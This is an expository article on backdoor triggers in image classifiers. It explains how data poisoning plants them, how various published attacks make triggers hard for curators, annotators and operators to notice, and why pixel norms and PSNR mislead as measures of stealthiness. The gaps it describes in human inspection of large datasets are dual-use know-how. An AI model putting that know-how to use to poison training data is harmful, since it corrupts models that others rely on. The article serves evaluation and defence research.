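# Visual stealthiness of image backdoor triggers: pixel norms as a measure of what human inspectors can see

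## Backdoor triggers and the difference between a clean and a poisoned image

A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a trained model that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern or has been transformed in a chosen way. That pattern or transformation is called the trigger. In an image classifier, which gives each picture one of a fixed set of labels, the hidden behaviour is usually a wrong label. For example, a model might label stop signs correctly unless they carry a particular sticker, in which case it labels them as speed limit signs. Attackers have reason to make triggers hard to see, because a person who notices one can delete the image from the training data or, if the model is already in use, distrust its answer. Visual stealthiness is how well a trigger escapes human notice.

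Attack papers often back a claim of visual stealthiness with a pixel norm, a single number for how much the trigger changes the image. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* that some researchers call a trigger "stealthy" when people cannot see it, while others mean that the poisoned images produce ordinary activations in the model's internal layers, that the backdoor leaves little trace in the weights, or that a particular defence fails to detect it. An attack can be stealthy in one of these senses but not the others, and a pixel norm measures only the change to the image.

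### How a few images plant a backdoor

A neural network takes an image as a list of numbers and returns a probability for each label. Its answer is the label with the highest probability. What happens in between depends on the network's parameters, often millions of them, and training is the search for good values. The trainer supplies images with known labels and a loss function $\mathcal{L}$, which is large when the network's answer is far from the known label. Write $f_\theta(x)$ for the network's output on image $x$ when its parameters are $\theta$. With $n$ training images, $x_1$ to $x_n$, and their labels, $y_1$ to $y_n$, training looks for the $\theta$ that makes the average loss $J$ smallest:

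$$J(\theta) = \frac{\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_1),\, y_1) + \dots + \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_n),\, y_n)}{n}$$

The algorithm searches in small steps. At each step, it draws a few images at random, computes which way to shift each parameter to lower the loss on them, and makes the shift. The network can learn to rely on any regularity that lowers the loss, because nothing in the formula requires it to use the features a person would.

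An attacker exploits this by adding a regularity to the training set. Suppose the target label, the answer the attacker wants, is "bird". The attacker applies the trigger to a small number of images, labels them all "bird", and gets them into the training set. The clean images push the parameters towards correct classification. The poisoned images share only a trigger and a label, so they push the parameters towards a shortcut from trigger to "bird". A large network can learn both. At test time it classifies clean images as usual but labels a triggered image "bird" whatever the image shows. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which started this line of work, examined a digit classifier trained this way and found filters in its first layer that responded specifically to the trigger.

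Clean accuracy is the share of untouched test images that the model labels correctly, and the attacker wants poisoning to leave it unchanged. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target label. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) exclude images that already belong to the target class from this count. If those images were included and there were ten equally common classes, a model that ignores the trigger would still score about 10% by labelling them correctly, so it is worth checking whether a paper excludes them.

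*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, defines the poisoning rate as the number of training images that carry the trigger divided by the size of the whole training set. Turner and colleagues instead give their rates as a share of the target class. They use CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes with 5,000 training images each, so their "6%" is 300 images, or 0.6% of the whole training set.

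Backdoor attacks can succeed when only a small fraction of the training images are poisoned. Tajalli and colleagues trained ResNet18, a common network, on CIFAR-10 and got 94.7% clean accuracy without poisoning. When they added a small patch as the trigger to 0.3% of the training images (150 pictures), clean accuracy was still 94.7% and the attack success rate was 100%. When they instead blended a faint pattern over the whole picture, also at 0.3%, clean accuracy and attack success rate were both 94.8%. Turner and colleagues had earlier made a patch attack work with about 75 images.

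Accuracy on held-out data, the usual check on a model, gives almost no sign of a backdoor, though it exposes cruder kinds of poisoning more easily. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compares backdoors with label flipping, in which the attacker assigns wrong labels and adds no trigger. Label flipping visibly lowered clean accuracy. The backdoors succeeded at least 96.7% of the time on two simple image datasets, and the largest drop in clean accuracy was 3.3 percentage points, when a fifth of the training data carried the trigger. Inspecting the images may still reveal the attack.

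### Relabelled and clean-label poisoning

In the attack just described, the label may be the easiest thing for a person to notice, because images of other things are now labelled as birds. Turner and colleagues tested how much this exposes the attack. They poisoned 100 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, trained a separate classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean, and used it to rank the whole training set by loss, expecting wrongly labelled images to have a high loss. Among the 300 or so highest-ranked images, they found about 20 of the poisoned ones, with labels that were plainly wrong. A person checking those images could notice the wrong labels without seeing the trigger. A tiny pixel change is therefore no evidence that the poisoned examples in a relabelled attack would survive inspection.

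A clean-label attack avoids the problem by poisoning only images that already belong to the target class, so every image labelled "bird" does show a bird. The simplest version, which adds the trigger and changes nothing else, fails. When Turner and colleagues tried it on a quarter of the target class, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. The formula above explains why. The network can already recognise a bird from its wings and beak, so the loss on that image is low and learning the trigger would barely reduce it.

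To solve this, they made the poisoned images harder to recognise before adding the trigger. They distorted each one enough to confuse a classifier, but not so much that a person would dispute the label, so the network had to rely on the trigger. In such an attack, a poisoned training image contains both the distortion and the trigger, while a test image contains only the trigger. A norm published for one kind of image therefore does not describe the other.

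### The image as a list of numbers

A colour image stores a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, so it has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. The network receives these values as a vector, which is a list in a fixed order. Files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 gives a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest step the file can record, called one grey level, is then 1/255, or about 0.004.

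Call the clean image $x$ and the poisoned image $x'$. The perturbation is one list subtracted from the other:

$$\delta = x' - x$$

If the trigger raises a value from 0.60 to 0.64, that entry of $\delta$ is 0.04. Where the trigger changes nothing, the entry is 0. A pixel norm reduces these 3,072 entries to one number, and each norm does so differently.

With a patch trigger, the perturbation depends on the image as well as the trigger. A trigger that pastes a 3 × 3 patch $p$ into one corner overwrites nine pixels, or 27 of the 3,072 values, and the perturbation at each of those positions is $p_i - x_i$. A white patch therefore produces entries close to 1, the largest change possible, on a dark corner and close to 0 on a snowy one. Because the perturbation differs from picture to picture, a single published norm for the trigger has to be an average or some other summary over many images.

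Blending works differently. Here the attacker mixes a pattern $k$ into the whole picture at a ratio $\alpha$:

$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta = \alpha\,(k - x)$$

Blending changes nearly every value, but since $k$ and $x$ both lie between 0 and 1, no value can change by more than $\alpha$. At a ratio of 0.2, the limit is 51 grey levels. The patch makes a few large changes, while the blend makes thousands of moderate ones. We can't tell from the arithmetic so far which a person would spot sooner.

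### From visible patches to hidden triggers

The triggers in *BadNets* were plainly visible. On handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel or a small group of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. On photographs of American traffic signs, they used a yellow square, a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. With each of these sign triggers, the network classified more than 90% of triggered stop signs as speed limit signs. Average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

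The trigger did not need to be discreet, because in Gu and colleagues' scenario a customer pays someone else to train the network and checks only the accuracy of the trained network, without having to see the poisoned images. Gu and colleagues did not claim that their triggers were invisible, but they noted in a footnote that an attacker who can choose the trigger freely could make it less noticeable.

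A few months later, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, objected that earlier work assumed too powerful an attacker, one who knew the model, controlled the training data, or could poison a large part of it. They imagined an insider who knows nothing about the model and can slip only a few images into a company's face-recognition data. The insider's colleagues might look at those images, so the trigger had to be hard to notice. To hide it, they blended the trigger into the image, testing two patterns, a Hello Kitty cartoon and random noise.

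Judging from their own sample images, Chen and colleagues found that at a ratio of 0.2 the cartoon showed up like a watermark, while the noise was still hard to notice. The two triggers looked quite different even though, by the formula above, neither can change any pixel value by more than 0.2.

Their headline result depends on how strongly the attacker blends in the noise pattern at test time. With 115 poisoned images among roughly 600,000, the attack success rate was 97% at a test-time blend ratio of 0.5, but 54% at 0.2, the ratio used in the training images. The images that reliably fooled the model therefore contained stronger noise than the hard-to-notice images used to poison it.

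In *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation*, Liao, Zhong and colleagues (2018) thought all of these triggers, including the blended ones, were too easy to see because they started from a picture, such as a logo, a flower or a cartoon. They designed the perturbation directly instead. Their trigger is a list of small changes $v$ that the attacker adds to the image, $x' = x + v$, with a cap on the largest change. The perturbation is now the same on every image that gets this trigger, except where adding $v$ would push a pixel value out of range. One version of $v$ is a faint, regular grid of altered pixels. For the other, they used a classifier to compute small changes that push images of one class towards the target class.

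In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2019) repeated the complaint that a human inspector would recognise most existing triggers. They also argued that the faint grid used by Liao and colleagues is too hard for an already trained network to learn, so the method works only when the attacker poisons the data before training begins. This seems overstated, because Liao and colleagues did backdoor already trained networks with the grid. Their success rates were above 98% on CIFAR-10, though only between 51% and 88% on traffic signs.

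Li and colleagues proposed two triggers. One hides a string of text in the lowest-order bits of the pixel values, and the other is a noise pattern that an optimiser keeps small. They acknowledged that a network easily learns a patch that contrasts sharply with its surroundings, and that making the patch fainter for people tends to make it fainter for the network too. A faint trigger can still work because networks can pick up differences that people miss.

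How much an attacker can change an image without being noticed depends on the people inspecting it, and the early papers had little evidence about what people notice. Liao and colleagues called stealthiness "difficult to quantify". They showed example images and computed two machine measures, one comparing short digital fingerprints of the clean and poisoned images, the other comparing their fine detail. Li and colleagues used two similarity scores meant to imitate human judgement. In both papers, the attacker could directly set the size of the pixel change, but readers had to infer when a change was small enough that a person would not notice it.

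## Who might look at the images, and when

Liao and colleagues mainly wanted triggers that people would miss in a poisoned training set, while Li and colleagues mainly wanted triggers that would be missed by administrators who check the images reaching a working system. People inspecting a training set and administrators see different images and have different information, so a trigger that one group misses may be obvious to the other. Some victims of a backdoor never see a poisoned training image.

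### The curator of a training set

A curator assembles or approves the training data. Liao and colleagues describe two ways poisoned images can get past the curator. An insider or intruder may add them before training starts, or an attacker may add them to new data that the owner later uses to update the model. The attacker need not get inside the organisation. *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-World Scenarios* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) considers a victim who supplements a small private collection with data from several online sources, some of them poisoned.

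The curator sees each image with its label, but usually without the clean original, which the attacker has no reason to supply. A pixel norm measures the distance from that original, so the curator can't make the comparison it describes. Example figures in attack papers can mislead in a similar way. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) shows a clean image beside its poisoned versions, with a magnified map of the differences underneath, so a reader may notice things that a curator looking at one poisoned image would miss.

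Inspectors sometimes have the original image to compare against. If the attacker has altered a copy of a well-known public dataset, anyone can subtract the published images from the copies, and even a change of one grey level will show up. Reviewers for *DreamRealm* (2026), a dataset of edited images for models that answer questions about pictures, examined the original and edited images together. They had both versions because the dataset's creators had made the edits themselves.

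### How a wrong label gives the image away

Turner and colleagues found that a curator can catch a relabelled image without seeing its trigger. Making the trigger fainter doesn't help the attacker, because a No Entry sign labelled "Ahead Only" then looks even more like a No Entry sign. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, point out that a victim can find such images by labelling the data again after downloading it.

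A wrong label is only weak evidence of an attack, since honest datasets also contain wrong labels. *OpenVeil* (2026) describes software that hides people in video datasets before release. A language model drew the boxes around people in its training frames, and a reviewer found errors in 17 of 271 randomly sampled boxes, most of them drawn around boots standing next to a pen. But a curator who assumes a poisoned image was mislabeled by accident will still delete it or correct its label, and either action removes it from the attack.

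This only works if the curator can work out the right label by looking at the picture. That is easy with birds and road signs. With the face-recognition data that Chen and colleagues had in mind, the curator would have to know what the employees look like.

Clean-label attacks avoid the mismatch between image and label, provided that every poisoned training image still looks correctly labelled to a human, which a pixel norm alone can't establish. Keeping the labels correct also makes the attack harder. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Backdoors*, cite an early clean-label attack by Barni and colleagues that had to alter more than 30% of the target class to work at all, and more than 40% to work well. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes clean-label attacks in general as having higher poisoning rates and lower success. Altering more images gives the curator more chances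 to notice one. Still, when the labels are right, only the pixel change can be seen, so a small norm is better evidence of stealth here than in a relabelled attack.

### The annotator who supplies the label

An annotator labels images that arrive without labels, so the attacker can't choose the label and has to rely on the annotator to read the picture correctly. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, study this case in active learning, where a model picks out the incoming images it is least sure about, people label them, and the model trains on them. Their attacker can alter some incoming images but can't change the original training data or interfere with the labelling. The attacker therefore adds the trigger to images that already belong to the target class, and adjusts them so that the model is likely to pick them. With 0.5% to 1% of the incoming images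 poisoned, the attack success rate reached 94%.

The annotator has no clean original to compare the image with, because the attacker changed it before it arrived. If the annotator doesn't notice the trigger, they assign the usual label and don't flag the image. Zhi and colleagues simulated this in their experiments with an automatic source of correct labels instead of people. The 94% figure therefore holds only if real annotators would also have labelled the poisoned images correctly and not flagged them.

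One of the two triggers used by Zhi and colleagues was a striped pattern with an amplitude of 50 grey levels, which they call "visually indistinguishable to humans". Nguyen and Tran list striped triggers of the same type among those that people spot easily. The disagreement may come partly from who is looking. Nguyen and Tran tested people whom they had taught what to look for, whereas an annotator's job is to name the object, so an annotator could see the stripes and still just write "ship". Zhi and colleagues also drew their incoming images from a collection already degraded by blur, noise and similar defects, where faint stripes might pass for another defect.

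### The operator of a deployed model

An operator sees the images that a model receives once it is in use. Li and colleagues imagine a company that controls access to its premises with a face-recognition model trained by a cloud provider. The malicious provider has trained the model to admit people wearing, say, a black hat or yellow-rimmed glasses. If administrators check the inputs and find even one suspicious image, they may audit and repair the model or drop the provider, and the attacker could lose the backdoor.

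The operator rarely has a clean original either, but does have the model's output. The backdoor is meant to make that output wrong, so the image and label mismatch again at this stage, and clean-label methods can't prevent it. An operator who sees a stop sign classified as a speed limit sign knows that the model has failed. The failure looks like an ordinary error if the trigger is invisible, but a bright square on the sign gives the operator a good idea of the cause.

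A visible trigger, such as the hat or glasses, needn't arouse suspicion and can be easier to use. One of Li and colleagues' own triggers changes the lowest-order bits of an image, so an attacker can't wear it and would have to alter the file somewhere between the camera and the model. Saha and colleagues object similarly to Liao and colleagues' trigger, because the attacker has to change many pixel values to set it off. They argue that being able to apply the trigger matters more during an attack than hiding it, so they hide it only in the training data.

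The poisoned training images made by Saha and colleagues have correct labels and show no visible trigger. Each pixel stays within 16 grey levels of its value in an ordinary picture of the target class, but the network's internal features for the image resemble those for a patched picture from another class. At test time the attacker pastes on the patch, which covers less than 2% of the picture. In one result, accuracy on unseen images fell from 98% to 40% when the patch was present. A curator inspecting the training images would see almost nothing unusual, although an operator looking at the test images could see the coloured square. Saha and colleagues argue that by then it may be too late to defend against the attack.

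*Sleeper Agent* (2021) criticises this method because the attacker must know which pretrained model the victim will build on. It presents an attack that doesn't require this knowledge but still uses a hidden change to the training data and a patch at test time. Turner and colleagues also suggest using a faint trigger in training and a fully visible one at test time, if nobody is checking the inputs then.

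### The customer who receives only the model

Nguyen and Tran assume that the attacker has total control over training and delivers the finished model to customers, who use it as it is. Their trigger slightly warps the image, moving its existing content instead of adding anything. As in Gu and colleagues' scenario, the customer doesn't see the poisoned training images, so the attacker gains nothing from making the changes to them faint or labelling them correctly. Nguyen and Tran therefore treat defences that examine training data as not applicable.

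The customer can try the model on clean images or run software that searches it for signs of a backdoor, but neither check involves looking at a poisoned image. The trigger's appearance starts to matter when the customer deploys the model and becomes its operator. The same applies to the malicious cloud provider in Li and colleagues' example, and to the most powerful attacker that Liao and colleagues consider, a cloud service that trains a client's model and sends it back. For these attacks, the relevant norm is the one measured on test inputs.

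### Whether anyone looks at large datasets

The concern about curators may be misplaced if nobody inspects the training data. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) warned that the demand for data was forcing practitioners to automate and outsource its curation. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion images with text from the web that its makers had cleaned with automatic filters. They found credit card and passport numbers in it. They also estimated that at least 136,000 images showed people's résumés, and that the face-blurring tool had missed real faces in at least 100 million images. A person would recognise a passport at a glance. If passports get through, a yellow square in the corner of a photograph probably does too, and the attacker gains little by making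 it fainter.

More recent collections also rely on software for most of the checking:

- Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026), in *MONET*, cut 2.9 billion images to 103.8 million. People inspected the 100 nearest neighbours of a few known unsafe images, and some pairs of near-duplicates to check a threshold. A model audited about 5 million images for demographic balance, with human review left for later.
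- Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues (2026), in *GPIC*, had a model filter about 110 million images for quality and safety. People compared pairs to decide what counted as a duplicate, and corrected captions for 1,520 images.
- The team behind *Sapiens2* (2026) reduced about 4 billion images to 1 billion, using "small human audits" to set the thresholds.

The people in these projects mostly tuned or chose the software. In *GPIC*, a model also writes every caption from the picture itself, instead of an annotator, so someone who uploads a poisoned photograph can't attach a false description and can attack only through the pixels.

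Cost explains much of this. The professional annotators for *DreamRealm* checked whether texts fitted images, handling 500 images an hour at 0.0568 yuan per image. At that rate, checking all 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 would take 100 hours and cost about 2,800 yuan. *MONET* would take about 208,000 hours and 5.9 million yuan, and CommonPool 25.6 million hours and 727 million yuan. Looking at every image is therefore quite feasible for the small datasets researchers often use to test attacks, but hardly feasible for the largest web collections.

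Even a person who inspects the images may do so only briefly. The reviewer for *OpenVeil* went through 3,194 video frames at a median of 0.6 seconds each, checking the boxes around people. A trigger well above the limit of human vision could go unnoticed in such a review.

People check parts of some large datasets. *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) combined more than 200 sources into a collection with 17 million images, and a reviewer audited a random sample from each source. Sampling each source separately means that even a small poisoned source gets checked, whereas a single sample from the whole collection might have missed it. But the reviewers were looking for missing annotations and bad formatting, so they were more likely to catch a wrong label than a faint pattern. Smaller projects can check a larger share of their images. A person verifies every new image before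 it enters *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026), a test set of photographs and AI-generated images.

Software can also direct people to the images most worth checking. In *AutoVDC* (2025), one model flags likely labelling errors, a second reviews them, and people need only look at the ones the second model confirms. Relabelled poisoned images are good candidates for such a list, as they were when Turner and colleagues ranked images by loss, but clean-label poisoned images have no labelling error to find.

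Other inspections happen only after something has gone wrong. Hong and colleagues recount how LAION-5B, a collection of 5 billion images with text, went offline in December 2023 after an outside researcher found child sexual abuse material in it. By then, developers had trained well-known image generators on parts of it. An investigator of a deployed model may have an easier task, because the failure points to a particular input. If the input came from a video camera, the frames just before it may show the same scene without the trigger, which is close to having the clean original. The investigator also looks for much longer, and may notice a trigger that would pass in a 0.6-second glance.

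## Computing the size of a pixel change

Every pixel norm is computed from the perturbation $\delta$, a list of $n$ changes, where $n$ is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. The norms differ mainly in how much weight they give one large change relative to many small ones.

### The four norms

L0 is the number of values that changed. A change of one grey level counts as much as a change from black to white. Papers may count pixels instead of values, so a 3 × 3 colour patch can have an L0 of 9 or 27.

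L1 is the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs:

$$\|\delta\|_1 = |\delta_1| + |\delta_2| + \dots + |\delta_n|$$

L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2 + \dots + \delta_n^2}$$

Because of the squaring, a change twice as large adds four times as much to the sum under the root.

L-infinity is the largest single change, wherever it occurs:

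$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

L1 and L2 are cases of one formula, which Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, write out for any positive $p$:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(|\delta_1|^p + \dots + |\delta_n|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

As $p$ grows, the largest change makes up more of the sum. In the limit as $p$ approaches infinity, which gives L-infinity its name, only that change matters.

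### Mean squared error and PSNR

Many papers report mean squared error (MSE) or peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) instead of L2, or alongside it. MSE is the average squared change:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_n^2}{n} = \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{n}$$

For colour images, *Image Thresholding* (2026) describes the usual practice as computing the MSE of each channel and averaging the three, which is the same as dividing the total squared error by all 3,072 values. Dividing that total by the 1,024 pixels instead gives an MSE three times as large.

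PSNR compares the MSE with the largest value a pixel can take, on a logarithmic scale measured in decibels (dB). With pixel values from 0 to 1, that peak is 1:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{MSE}} = 10\log_{10} n - 20\log_{10}\|\delta\|_2$$

A higher PSNR means a smaller change, and two identical images have an infinite PSNR. For a CIFAR-10 image, the formula becomes 34.9 − 20 log₁₀(L2). Halving L2 raises PSNR by 6 dB at any image size.

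L2, MSE and PSNR therefore always rank perturbations in the same order for images of the same size. Wang and Bovik (2009) noted that PSNR is useful for comparing images with different ranges of pixel values but otherwise adds nothing to MSE. Papers still report both. *Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) supports a claim of "low distortion" with an average MSE of 0.0033 and a PSNR of 24.76 dB, among other scores. An MSE of 0.0033 corresponds to a PSNR of 24.8 dB, so the two figures count as one piece of evidence.

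### A patch against a faint shift

Suppose the first of two triggers for a 32 × 32 colour image is a 3 × 3 patch that changes all 27 of its values (nine pixels with three channels each) by 0.8. The second shifts every value in the image by 8 grey levels, or 8/255 ≈ 0.0314.

For the patch, L1 is 27 × 0.8 = 21.6. The squared changes add up to 27 × 0.64 = 17.28, so L2 is √17.28 ≈ 4.16 and MSE is 17.28 / 3,072 ≈ 0.0056. For the shift, L1 is 3,072 × 0.0314 ≈ 96.4, and L2 is √3,072 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74.

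| Measure | Patch | Shift | Smaller change |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (values) | 27 | 3,072 | patch |
| L1 | 21.6 | 96.4 | patch |
| L2 | 4.16 | 1.74 | shift |
| L-infinity | 0.8 | 0.031 | shift |
| PSNR | 22.5 dB | 30.1 dB | shift |

The patch changes the image less than the shift does in L1, but more in L2. Each change in the patch is 25.5 times as large as each change in the shift. In L1, the patch's 27 changes therefore count as much as 27 × 25.5 ≈ 690 of the shift's changes, and the shift makes far more than that. L2 squares each change, so one patch change counts as much as 25.5² ≈ 650 shift changes, and all 27 count as much as about 17,600. The shift can make at most 3,072 changes, because the image has only that many values.

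The two norms disagree over a wide range of shift strengths. The shift matches the patch in L1 at 1.8 grey levels and in L2 at 19.1 grey levels. At any strength in between, the patch is smaller by L1 and the shift is smaller by L2, so an author who is free to choose the norm can make either trigger look stealthier.

### The same conflict in measured triggers

Tajalli and colleagues measured the triggers of ten attacks on several datasets, so the conflict can be checked on real attacks. Their small *BadNets*-style trigger resembles the patch, and the *WaNet* warp, which makes small changes over much of the image, resembles the shift. Tiny-ImageNet, the second dataset below, has photographs of 64 × 64 pixels, or 12,288 values.

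| Dataset | Trigger | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | patch | 13.2 | 2.84 | 0.811 | 25.8 dB |
| CIFAR-10 | warp | 46.5 | 1.42 | 0.173 | 31.5 dB |
| Tiny-ImageNet | patch | 58.4 | 4.99 | 0.73 | 26.5 dB |
| Tiny-ImageNet | warp | 317 | 4.94 | 0.35 | 26.6 dB |

On CIFAR-10, the patch's L1 norm is less than a third of the warp's, but its L2 norm is twice as large. On Tiny-ImageNet, the two triggers have almost equal L2 norms and PSNR, but their L1 norms differ by a factor of more than five. Readers of a paper that reported only L2 and PSNR could not tell these two triggers apart.

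When a paper gives both L1 and L2, a reader can estimate how widely a trigger spreads its changes. If a trigger changes $k$ values by the same amount, L1 divided by L2 is exactly $\sqrt{k}$. If the changes are unequal, the square of that ratio is less than the number of changed values. For the Tiny-ImageNet patch, (58.4 / 4.99)² is about 137 values, or roughly 1% of the image. For the warp, the result is about 4,100 values, or a third of the image.

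By PSNR, the plain patch changes the picture less than the "low distortion" *Lilith* does. *Lilith* averages 24.76 dB, which is lower than the patch's PSNR on either dataset.

### Image size

A norm is hard to interpret without knowing the image size. If a trigger changes every value by the same amount, L1 grows with the number of values and L2 with its square root, so an image with four times as many values has four times the L1 and twice the L2. MSE and PSNR stay the same because both divide by $n$.

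By contrast, a patch of fixed size changes the same number of values in a large image as in a small one, so L1 and L2 stay the same. The MSE is lower in the larger image because it averages over more unchanged values, and the PSNR is therefore higher.

Two attacks that Tajalli and colleagues measured show both patterns. BppAttack reduces the number of colour levels across the whole picture. DFBA, which plants its backdoor by editing a trained model, uses a patch of fixed size. Imagenette is a set of larger photographs, which the researchers scaled to 80 × 80 pixels.

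| Dataset | Values per image | BppAttack L1 | BppAttack L2 | BppAttack PSNR | DFBA L1 | DFBA L2 | DFBA PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 24.6 | 0.525 | 40.5 dB | 13.5 | 2.99 | 25.3 dB |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 12,288 | 96.3 | 1.04 | 40.6 dB | 13.3 | 3.01 | 31.3 dB |
| Imagenette | 19,200 | 151 | 1.30 | 40.6 dB | 13.5 | 3.05 | 33.1 dB |

BppAttack changes a typical value by the same amount on Imagenette as on CIFAR-10, but its L1 norm is six times as large on Imagenette because the images contain more values. DFBA's patch has a much higher PSNR in a larger image, although the patch itself is no fainter. Dividing by the number of values corrects the comparison for a trigger that covers the whole image but distorts it for a patch. No single correction works for both, so a paper should state the image size and, for a patch, the patch size.

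### The scale of the pixel values

Some papers represent pixel values from 0 to 255 and others from 0 to 1. Converting to the larger scale multiplies L1, L2 and L-infinity by 255, and MSE by 255² = 65,025. L0 doesn't change. The faint shift in the example has an L2 of 1.74 on the smaller scale and 443 on the larger.

Sen and colleagues use the 0 to 255 scale and images of 299 × 299 pixels, both of which make L1 norms larger. One of their perturbations has a median L1 norm of 1,068,581. Dividing this by the 268,203 values in the image gives an average change of about 4 grey levels, half the shift in the example.

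PSNR is the same on both scales as long as the peak matches the scale, at 1 or 255. Computing the MSE on values from 0 to 1 but using a peak of 255 makes the PSNR 48 dB too high. The patch in the example would go from 22.5 dB to 70.6 dB. A reader can catch this mistake when a paper also gives L2 and the image size, since those two numbers determine the PSNR.

Normalisation is harder to undo. Before an image enters a network, the software usually subtracts each colour channel's average over the dataset and divides by that channel's standard deviation. The subtraction cancels when we compare two images, but the division doesn't. If the standard deviation is 0.25, every change becomes four times as large, so a shift of 8 grey levels has an L-infinity norm of 0.125 instead of 0.031. A reader who didn't know the images were normalised would take 0.125 to mean a shift of 32 grey levels. When the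 three channels have different standard deviations, no single factor converts a normalised L2 norm back exactly.

The same problem arises outside backdoor research. *Similarity and Quality Metrics for MR Image-To-Image Translation* (2024), a survey of scores for comparing medical scans, warns that the scale of MSE and related errors depends strongly on the range of pixel values and the normalisation method. Tajalli and colleagues avoid this problem for triggers that work on raw pixels by normalising only just before the image enters the model, so a limit on L-infinity is still expressed in grey levels.

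### Clipping to the valid range

Adding a pattern to an image can push pixel values below 0 or above 1. Software normally clips these values to 0 or 1, respectively, which makes the actual change smaller than the pattern the attacker added.

If an attacker adds 0.8 to every value in the nine pixels of the example patch, and those values start at 0.5 (mid-grey), each sum is 1.3, which clips to 1. Each value therefore changes by only 0.5, so the L2 norm of the change is 2.60 instead of 4.16, and the L1 norm is 13.5 instead of 21.6. A paper would report the larger sizes if it measured the added pattern, and the smaller ones if it measured the difference between the original and final images.

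*Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (Rauber and Bethge, 2020) gives a way to scale random noise and other perturbations so that they have the desired norm after clipping. Scaling the noise to that norm and then clipping leaves it too small, but scaling it up to compensate causes more clipping. As the scale factor rises, each pixel value changes steadily until it reaches 0 or 1 and then stops. Rauber and Bethge sort the values by the factor at which each one stops. Between two neighbouring stopping points, the squared L2 norm increases linearly with the square of the factor, so they can solve exactly for the factor they need. Two papers that both state an L2 limit of 1 can therefore apply different amounts of change, if one rescales the noise to reach the limit after clipping and the other does not.

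Narcissus is a clean-label attack that adds an optimised pattern to the image. On CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues measured an L-infinity of 16 grey levels for its training images and exactly three times that, 48, for its test images. L2 rose slightly less than threefold, from 3.43 to 9.98, probably because the stronger test pattern was clipped more often at the limits of the pixel range. PSNR also differed widely, at 24.2 dB for the training images and 14.9 dB for the test images.

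### Rounding to whole grey levels

A computer can work with fractions of a grey level, so an attack paper may measure a change that an ordinary image file can't store.

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, used a faint chessboard trigger on CIFAR-10 to test a backdoor detector. The trigger brightens every other pixel in all three channels, which changes 1,536 values, and has an L2 norm of 0.2. Each value changes by about 0.2 / √1,536 ≈ 0.0051, or 1.3 grey levels. They state that they ignore limited precision and let a pixel take any real value in its range.

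Saving these images as 8-bit files would round nearly every change of 1.3 grey levels to 1, which lowers L2 from 0.2 to about 0.154. Xiang and colleagues tried chessboards with an L2 as low as 0.01, less than a tenth of a grey level per value. Below an L2 of about 0.077, the typical change is under half a grey level, and rounding would erase most or all of the trigger. An attack that succeeds on unrounded images at such a norm may not work through image files.

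Rounding can also make a change larger. *Walking on the Edge* (2019), which studies small changes that fool an already trained classifier, models rounding as a random error of up to half a grey level added to each value. When the changes are large compared with one grey level, these errors raise L2 slightly on average. For a CIFAR-10 image, they add only about 0.004 to the squared L2, which would turn a norm of 1 into 1.002. Rounding tends to reduce the L2 of small changes and often wipes them out. It therefore matters mostly for the faintest triggers.

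The remedy is to clip and round the image before measuring the change. Sen and colleagues define the perturbed image as the clipped and rounded one, so their norms measure the change in the picture a person would see on the screen.

### Averages over many images

*On the computation of PSNR for a set of images or video* reports that researchers have no agreed method for computing PSNR over a test set. Some compute the PSNR of each image and average the results, while others average the MSEs and convert that average to a single PSNR. Some measure only the brightness channel.

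If two poisoned images have MSEs of 0.0001 and 0.01, their PSNRs are 40 dB and 20 dB, which average 30 dB. Their average MSE is 0.00505, which corresponds to a PSNR of 23 dB. The average PSNR is never lower than the PSNR computed from the average MSE, and it is clearly higher when the trigger is faint on most images and strong on a few. Neither average shows that one image is at 20 dB.

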